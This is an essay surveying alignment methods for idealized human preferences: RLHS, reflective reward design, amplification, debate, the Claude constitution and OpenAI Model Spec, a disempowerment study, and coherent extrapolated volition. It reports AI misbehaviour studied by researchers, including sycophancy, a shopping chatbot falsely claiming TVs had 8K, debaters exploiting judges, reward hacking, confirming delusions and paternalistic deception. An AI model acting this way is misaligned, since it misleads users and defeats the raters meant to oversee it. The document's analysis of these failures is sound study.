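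The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, though OpenAI also acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Those users were presumably sincere, but someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and might judge differently only after seeing the plan fail or reading a more critical reply.

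In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a more idealized target, because people judge the assistant after seeing some of the consequences. But it may still not be idealized enough. A man whose assistant has told him for a year that his sister is to blame for their quarrel may be entirely satisfied with the assistant, even if it is wrong.

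### Rating after the consequences

Waiting a year for every rating would make training very slow, and some people would suffer from the bad advice in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

The main test used an imaginary shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three televisions on sale. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had 8K resolution when none did. Under RLHS, the evaluator rates the chatbot only after finding out whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. An AI model simulates this outcome and need not see the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

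During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71, although the evaluator gave it close to full marks. Hindsight ratings raised the average to 0.18. The average was still 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

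Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy an item, and again after the buyers learned whether it met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
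| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Collecting more ratings before then, or more careful ones, would probably not have shown which chatbot was better.

Even here, hindsight was incomplete, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable television, they would never have known. The researchers also told participants what to look for. The study therefore shows that hindsight can correct a forecast, but it does not resolve what to do when living with a choice changes what a person wants.

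The mathematics behind RLHS has the same restriction. Suppose the simulation runs for N steps, each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and a discount factor γ makes each step count for less than the one before. When the evaluator compares two courses of action, cutting the simulation short can distort the difference in value by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, this is about 3.1 for a ten-step simulation and less than 0.05 for a fifty-step one. A long enough simulation therefore brings the rating arbitrarily close to a verdict on the whole future. But the proof assumes that the person's preferences don't change. It would cover a woman who learns that she hates island winters, but not one who develops a new taste for solitude during her third winter there.

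### Helping the rater reflect

Showing a rater the consequences doesn't help much if the rater hasn't worked out what they care about. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to help raters work this out through conversation. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker collect apples and judged whether it behaved respectfully towards the other workers, who had their own orchards. Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked for a response. Participants whose idea of respect had changed could comment on the examples again. The system then asked about cases where the participant's view was still unclear.

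The language model used the whole conversation to predict the participant's verdicts on new cases. It scored 68% on a measure that corrects for one verdict being more common than the other. A version that had the participant's comments on examples but not the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The model scored 65% with the reflective conversation and 53% without it.

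The studies are unusual in testing value questions, but they are small. After the conversation, participants gave the verdicts that served as the correct answers, and several said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. The predictions may therefore have improved partly because the system influenced the answers it later predicted. In the car study, a simple network trained on 30 of a participant's own verdicts reached 79% accuracy, better than the conversational system.

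People disagreed widely about what respect meant. The researchers counted 12 features that participants used to judge it, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and only two participants used the same set. A single reward model for everyone would have averaged these views into a standard that perhaps nobody held.

Kanwal and Tran would set the person's later approval as a limit on what an AI may do. Their AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of an outcome after thinking it over. They measure failures of it as

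J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

The symbol τ stands for everything that happens up to time T, including what the AI does and how the person's beliefs and preferences change, and θ_T stands for the person's preferences at time T. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from time T, and is high if they think some readily available alternative would have been better. The AI may follow a course of action only if J stays within a set tolerance.

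Suppose an assistant coaches a man for a marathon. In week three he is sore and wishes he had never started, in week twenty he is proud of his medal, and five years later he blames the race for his bad knee. The coaching passes the test if T is week twenty, but fails if T is week three or five years later. Kanwal and Tran accept that the result depends on T. They also leave open how to measure D and which parts of the past count as revisable.

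The formula requires less reflection than its name suggests. It doesn't require the man at time T to be well informed or thoughtful, so his "reflective" verdict could be based on his mood that day. A separate constraint only bars the AI from increasing his factual errors. The AI might also win his approval by changing his preferences, so Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast it may shift them.

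### A person with thousands of helpers

Some answers are too complicated for a rater to judge even with hindsight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way around this called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to produce the combined answer by itself in one step. Copies of this better assistant help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

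At first the assistant answers at random, so the person works more or less alone. Once the assistant can handle easy questions, its help improves the person's answers to harder ones, and the assistant learns from those answers. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, the final answer draws on the work of 19,531 people, one for each question. In the limit, the assistant approximates an "exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

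Amplification therefore aims at what the person would conclude with a vast amount of help. This is very deep in information and in total thought, but shallow in other respects. Every member of the imaginary team is the person as they are now, working on a small problem for a short time. Nobody in it grows wiser over the decades. (Christiano had sketched a different idea in 2012, in which one simulated person reflects for a very long time.)

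As Christiano and colleagues explain, the goal is implicit in how the person combines the smaller answers. No outside standard defines a good answer, and combining the smaller ones usually involves both facts and value judgments. Because the person judges at each step, nobody has to infer from their behaviour which of their choices were mistakes. But the copies share the person's blind spots. If the person always gives money a little too much weight, every copy does too.

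The 2018 experiments used a fixed program instead of people to split puzzles into smaller questions. There were five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The assistant learned to solve them almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers. This shows the training can be stable, but a person may not be able to split a question like "What do I owe my parents?" into parts that small.

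### The best case on each side

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner. The debaters can choose the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

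In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until neither has a point that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are skilled and chose their best lines, the result is evidence of how the others would have gone.

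The answer that debate aims at has a precise form. Write H for the judge's final verdict, q for the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements in turn. The first debater can win if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

In words, the answer has a defence that this judge would accept against every possible attack. Irving and colleagues used this formula to show that, in theory, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle questions far too hard to answer alone. This result depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

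For factual questions that assumption is plausible, because an honest debater can narrow the disagreement to something the judge can check. It is less clear what the judge could check in a dispute about values. A debater can sway someone without saying anything false, by dwelling on one consideration and skilfully neglecting another. Irving and colleagues saw a related danger in belief bias, people's habit of judging an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They also wondered whether argument could move people away from mistaken moral feelings.

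Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were more open than most about the idealization involved. They wanted AI to serve what people choose once it is "suitably corrected by reflection". One way to define this is as the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, no biases and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and debate is a practical attempt to approximate it. Irving and Askell doubted that the idea was well defined for real people, and cited Sugden's criticism of the inner rational agent. They also expected debate to magnify judges' existing tendencies, improving the answers of those willing to give up a bias once someone points it out and worsening the answers of those who enjoy hearing it confirmed.

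### A job abroad and a frail father

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a much better job abroad. Her widowed father is becoming frail and hopes she will stay. The four methods train the assistant towards different kinds of advice.

| Method | Who judges, and after what | What the assistant learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | A rater who has read two replies | The advice that reads better |
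| Hindsight | A rater who has also read a simulated account of the next few years | The advice that seems to turn out better |
| Amplification | A person whose helpers have answered hundreds of smaller questions | The conclusion that person would draw |
| Debate | A judge who has heard skilled advocates for going and for staying | The advice that survives every objection |

Under immediate ratings, "Your father would want you to be happy" may do well, because it is kind and reassures the daughter, and the rater doesn't know whether it is true. In the hindsight version, the rater reads a simulation in which the father falls in the second winter and a neighbour finds him hours later, while the daughter is running a department she loves. This is much better information about the choice, but the rater still has to judge whether her career makes up for his fall.

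With amplification, the person in charge might ask how likely the father is to need daily care, what it would cost, and how often his daughter could fly home. Helpers can break these questions down until they reach facts. The person would also ask how much she owes a father who raised her alone. Helpers could divide that question too, perhaps by asking whether it matters that he never asked for anything in return. But somebody eventually has to judge how much it matters, using the values they already have.

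In a debate, the advocate for going might point out that the father once told her never to turn down a chance for his sake. The other debater might answer that he said it before his diagnosis. Both points are relevant, and hearing them may lead the judge to a considered view that no single reply could have given. But whoever speaks last may also win, because each new consideration feels decisive while it is fresh. In that case, no answer survives every objection. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too close to call, and that might be the honest answer here.

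None of the four methods specifies whose values to use. If the judge is a stranger who moved abroad at twenty and never regretted it, more facts and better arguments will only make that stranger's opinion better informed. An assistant meant for this woman would need her, or a good model of her, as the judge.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether debate leads judges to the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they know. Irving and Askell listed this first among their requirements for an experiment, and it is why most tests concern facts.

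In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started out with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

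Debate thus helped people correct some of their mistakes, but more than four in ten still chose the wrong one of two statements. Panels of judges with weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The benefit may also have been limited to the points debated. When the researchers asked about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

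Developers often use AI judges because human ones are slow and expensive, but debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. In discussions among similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

Carro and colleagues review other recent experiments, which also use tasks with checkable answers. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues improved models' mathematics by training them through debate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what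 the developer intended) than training on an AI's ratings.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study led by Carro, is an exception because it used subjective questions. The researchers recorded which side each model favoured, then described a judge who disagreed with it and let the model choose which side to argue. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, but they were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had initially favoured. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. The study measures persuasion, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment improved. But the second speaker's advantage is worrying, because speaking order has no bearing on whether the woman should go abroad.

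This suggests a way to test debate on value questions without knowing the right answers. Researchers can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. Irving and Askell proposed using job applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American. The name shouldn't affect who gets an interview, even if nobody knows which applicants deserve one. If a few rounds of debate narrowed the gap in verdicts between the names, that would be evidence that debate corrects a judge's values as well as their facts. For the woman with the job offer, researchers could run the debate twice with the advocates in the opposite order, and treat her verdict as considered only if it came out the same.

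## What published rules tell AI assistants to do with a user's wants

Raters and judges need criteria for a good reply, and two leading developers have published theirs. In January 2026 Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and judgment it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. OpenAI first released its Model Spec, a set of rules for its models' behaviour, in May 2024, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. Developers now often generate training data from such texts as well as collecting human ratings, so the texts are the nearest thing to an official answer on how far an assistant may depart from what its user asks.

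Neither company treats its rules as final or assumes that its models fully follow them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expects the constitution to evolve. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the October rules, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Reading a request

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, and it notices another. Claude should mention the second bug, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work. The programmer also has standards too obvious to state, such as not wanting the program rewritten in a different language. If they insist on a clumsy fix, Claude can say it is clumsy but should then write it, because the program is theirs.

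In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new version is based on five values. The basic one is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's own agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer.

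| What the assistant considers | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | A starting point, to be read sensibly | Both the letter and the spirit count |
| Final goal | The aim behind the request | What matters to the person |
| Unstated standards | Standards the person would take for granted | Context, social norms and professional norms |
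| Autonomy | The person's right to decide matters within their own purview | The person's ability to understand, choose and act |
| Long-term well-being | Care for it, without flattery or moralizing | Possible regrets and deeper commitments, which the model can raise |
| Endorsement on reflection | A test of whether reliance on Claude is healthy | A reason to check with the user |
| Growth of moral traditions | A guide for Claude's own ethics | No licence for a model to choose society's future |

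The first few rows require little more than what the friend who brings lemonade does. The last row goes beyond anything a single user could want or confirm.

OpenAI also ranks its rules. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, but nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation. Some root-level rules protect users from their own requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe one from October 2025 that discourages the assistant from contributing to a person's isolation or emotional reliance on it, even if the person sees it as a companion. A lonely man who wants the assistant to be his only friend can't switch this rule off by asking. Perhaps he would agree with it after a year of better company, but the rule depends on OpenAI's judgment of what is good for him, not on whether he would agree.

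### What the user would endorse on reflection

Anthropic judges a user's reliance on Claude by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude to write a script may be happy never to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer may not endorse having Claude do all the work. Anthropic wants Claude to consider such wishes, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user would be. This approach includes second-order desires, but mostly ones that the user has expressed or that Claude can ask about.

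When a user makes a request, OpenAI wants the model to consider how they might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, according to a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

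Accurately predicting what someone will decide is not the same as having their decision. An employer may be nearly certain that a candidate will accept a job, but can't put her on the payroll until she does. As with informed consent in medicine, an AI should use extrapolation only to work out what to ask the user, not to replace the user's answer.

Asking the user works less well when nobody is available to answer. An assistant handling a week's correspondence overnight can't wake its user about every doubtful sentence, so it needs a threshold for how likely and how serious a regret must be before it stops to ask. A lower threshold prevents more angry emails that the user would regret, but it also causes more interruptions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

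### What moral traditions might grow into

In both texts, idealization goes furthest on Claude's own ethics. Anthropic wants these to stay grounded in values, and in kinds of growth and reflection, that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognize and endorse. It notes that those traditions are still developing and improving by their own standards, and it doesn't want present-day mistakes to limit Claude. Carlsmith helped write the document, despite his doubts about the authority of idealized values.

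Anthropic gives Claude much less freedom to act on unconventional conclusions than to reach them. Claude should keep a very strong default towards conventional behaviour, and should take a conclusion that clashes badly with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgment. So Claude may think that future generations will condemn some ordinary practice, and may say so if a user asks, but it may not sabotage the practice on those generations' behalf.

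OpenAI is warier of the idea itself. It warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. In March 2026, OpenAI also said it did not want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, in order to protect human autonomy. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. This difference would matter most in situations neither company foresaw, where no rule applies and a model must rely on something else.

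### A bookshop in a small village

Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into a bookshop in a village of 900 people. She shows an assistant her business plan and asks to hear only its strengths. The rent is low, she knows the trade, and there is no other bookshop within twenty miles. But her sales forecast assumes every household will buy a book a week.

Under the constitution, Claude can choose what to emphasize, and it can praise the rent and her experience because the praise is true. But it must not tell even a white lie or create a false impression through selective emphasis. A list of strengths might create one if she takes it as a verdict on the plan. Claude could therefore give her the list, add that it has left out a problem that could make the shop fail, and offer to explain. If she declines, Claude has reason to leave the decision to her, because Anthropic generally favours autonomy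 when someone's choice is legal and the risk falls mainly on them.

OpenAI's rules lead to much the same reply for different reasons. The company has long discouraged sycophancy, but its models have not always complied. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update among the gaps between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. The February 2025 version of the rules, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, put the rule against sycophancy at user level, so a user who explicitly asks for praise can have it. But the October 2026 passage on reflection gives the model a reason to mention the forecast first, since she may have overlooked it and would probably want to know before signing a lease.

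Her reasons for asking also matter. If her bank has already sent her four pages of objections and she wants some encouragement before a meeting, a list of strengths misleads nobody, and an assistant that remembers the bank's letter can just write the list. An assistant that has only the plan and the request has to guess why she is asking, but it can add a sentence about the forecast, which will take her only a moment to read if she didn't need it.

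### Conversations that people like and later regret

Many users want an assistant to agree with them or decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for the harm this might do. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

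One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation was severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information. It was severe for value judgments if the user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude, and for actions if the user systematically handed over decisions across many parts of life. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly forgiving standard on a four-level scale.

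| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health, or about society and culture | About 5% each |
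| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 cases. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then later said things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted conspiracy theories mostly kept believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

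Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. But it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, so later approval can't be relied on to catch mistakes that people never discover.

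A reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The main sample dates from a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show the effect of publication.

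Under this measure, a conversation may count as potentially distorting even if Claude's value judgment is right, as when a woman describes a partner who controls her money and reads her messages, and Claude calls this abusive. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves, and would rather Claude helped her clarify hers. That limit is reasonable when someone asks whether to forgive a friend, but less so when a person has lost confidence in her own judgment because of the treatment she describes. The researchers accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that users' approval may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

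### Training against common preferences

People ask for something different when they describe an assistant in the abstract. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed descriptions of how an AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. People who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, including citing sources, relying on experts and being willing to voice unpopular views. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, so they show what people say they want from AI rather than what they would want after careful thought.

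Kazeev and Phan argue that developers already favor such aspirations over what people reward in practice. People lie, flatter and share false stories, and in some places treat bribery as normal, yet developers regard lying by an AI as a defect to reduce. Kazeev and Phan want to make this preference explicit. They say an AI should aim for competence, meaning help that works, within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Users and cultures could still differ in style and in legitimate trade-offs between values.

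For the bookshop, competence means judging advice by whether the business succeeds, if success is her goal. But a system trained only on outcomes might learn to frighten her out of a doomed plan by hiding the plan's strengths. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. They see it as the reverse of sycophancy, because it deceives people for their own good rather than to win their approval. They therefore make honesty a constraint that no improvement in outcomes can outweigh. The assistant can choose how and when to say something, as an honest doctor does, but it can't invent a risk.

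Kazeev and Phan's argument depends on idealization more than its opposition to human preferences suggests. They defend the constraints as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. This puts a reflective preference above an impulsive one, as people do when they limit their own phone use. This defense is most convincing for honesty, which many people ask for and then fail to reward. Lawfulness is harder to defend this way, because many people would, on reflection, want help evading an unjust law. Kazeev and Phan accept that some laws are unjust and say their main concern is predictable, impartial rules.

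### Values with reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also rejects relying on preferences alone, but it proposes using people's own values rather than a fixed floor. A preference ranking can show that someone puts career before family, but not whether they do so out of ambition or because of pressure from others. The usual corrections are to ask what the person would prefer with full information, or to disregard choices made under conditions such as addiction. But the preferences themselves don't determine what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, so whoever makes the correction has to rely on some view of what matters.

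A related criticism of constitutions and specs is that they can mention care, autonomy and well-being without defining what kind of thing a value is or how one value supports another, so the model has to work that out for itself. It can get this wrong. For example, an automated moderator might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how it connects to their other concerns. Such a model should separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. It should also distinguish changes in values that someone would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. For instance, when a user asks about health, an assistant might find out that they want vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

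The proposal's supporters concede that it is still mostly theoretical, and it is also subject to the problem they identify. They want to recognize values partly by whether most people would see them as legitimate. This test helps exclude compulsive scrolling, but it could also exclude a hermit's love of solitude. Kazeev and Phan worry about the opposite error, since a process that gives weight to everyone's values may endorse some that are cruel or corrupt.

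Asking for reasons can still change the advice a lot. If the woman wants a bookshop because she needs an income, the sales forecast is the most important page of her plan. If she wants one because the village has had nowhere to meet since the pub closed, an assistant could suggest opening two days a week in the church hall, which would let her keep most of her savings.

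## Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a way to decide what an AI far more capable than any human should do with the world. Nobody can ask all eight billion people, and most of them wouldn't know how to answer. The AI would instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where those predicted wants agree.

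Arbital gives two main reasons for going so far beyond what people say they want now. The first is that people today may be making mistakes they can't see. If the ancient Greeks had built an AI, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, and it could have gone on doing so long after anyone wanted them. The second is that people who disagree about the right outcome may still agree on a way of finding it. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it, especially before they know the result.

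### What each clause adds

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

| Clause | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Beliefs about the world | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. |
| Thought faster | Time, and skill at reasoning | After another week's thought, a person finds the simpler way to fetch a banana. |
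| Were more the people we wished we were | Self-knowledge, and desires about desires | Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve if he hated him less. |
| Had grown up farther together | Company, over many years | The AI predicts people who have influenced one another, unlike someone alone in a padded cell. |

The third clause calls for much more idealization than the diamond case. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts other people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and made up this reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Watson's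 doubt about the authority of second-order desires has less force here, because Fred's moral belief supports his wish to hate less.

The fourth clause adds other people, partly because Yudkowsky thinks social life includes forces that make people nicer. Social life also includes trash-talk television, so he would let the extrapolated people judge which influences to leave out. This looks circular, since their judgment depends on who has influenced them. He answers that the AI can work in steps, first working out what people would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then what those wiser people would count as wisdom, while keeping track of how far it has moved from the people it started with.

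Yudkowsky also wants the AI to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, using only the parts of themselves they would want it to use. This can conflict with the first clause. Some readers discussing *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) expect that religious people might lock in their values to avoid ever losing their faith. If a man's faith rests on a false belief, the result may depend on whether the AI first corrects the belief or asks him how he wants to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent.

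### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes extrapolated volitions using three measures, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were.

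| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is what they have actually decided | Box A |
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained | Box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Sparing Steve |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | A far-future passion for cheesecake |

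A want can be close but unpredictable, like the desire for a banana, or distant and fairly certain. Extrapolating the wish to be a better person adds distance, but it can raise or lower spread. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, Fred's regret about Steve would seem as easy to understand as his regret about the wrong box.

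### A strong veto and a weak command

Spread, muddle and distance determine how much the AI may do, and they should all weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

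The AI also needs more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future. Ruling out a narrow set of futures takes less agreement than steering humanity into such a set. The strength and clarity of preferences matter too, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

The asymmetry between objections and commands makes sense when an objection leaves people free to do many other things and a mistaken objection is easier to reverse than a mistaken command. But many objections would require large changes. Yudkowsky's list of ordinary practices that might horrify later generations includes sending children to school. If distant selves objected to that, the AI would have to close every school or find another way to educate children, and either would feel like a command to parents.

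Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky gives these rules less weight. He had been treating CEV both as a nice place to live and as what he calls an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs. An initial dynamic only has to determine what humanity wants, including what should replace the procedure itself. The rules about influence are guesses about what would make a nice place to live. They add complexity, and a good initial dynamic should be able to derive them if people want them.

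Yudkowsky also worried that the programmers' initial rules would be hard to remove. If every large change needs broad agreement, humanity may never get far from the programmers' first attempt. The requirement to compromise is itself one of these rules, and people who have to compromise on whether to abandon it will probably keep it. He therefore wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

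This gives up much of the protection, because rewriting the procedure that governs everything else is about as strong a command as extrapolated people could give, and the weak-command rule might no longer apply. Yudkowsky still keeps some of the idea in answers at the end of the paper, where he suggests extrapolating until people's medium-distance wishes agree and don't conflict with long-distance vetoes. He also says he would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition.

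### When people still disagree

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove some disagreements, because people often differ over facts, reason badly, or act on impulses they would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposing wishes, whereas the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

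That may be true of enemies who hate each other, but it doesn't help a group that most people merely disregard. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. (Someone with an off switch might check the result first.)

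*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticizes CEV as a form of "mistake theory", which treats disagreement as error about a set of values that can be discovered. *Positive Alignment* likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and aims at nearer goals pursued by many different people. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to CEV, because Yudkowsky says "coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wants agree and keep other possibilities open, not that all their wants will agree. If nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turned them into paperclips, but tastes in pizza still differed, the AI should stop the paperclip-maker and let people choose their own pizza. The criticism is stronger when applied to how CEV puts agreement among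 idealized people ahead of disagreement among actual ones.

If almost nothing coheres, the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer. The programmers could then try another definition of what humanity wants, though Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he would allow only about three attempts. Arbital explains that if they tried a dozen, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

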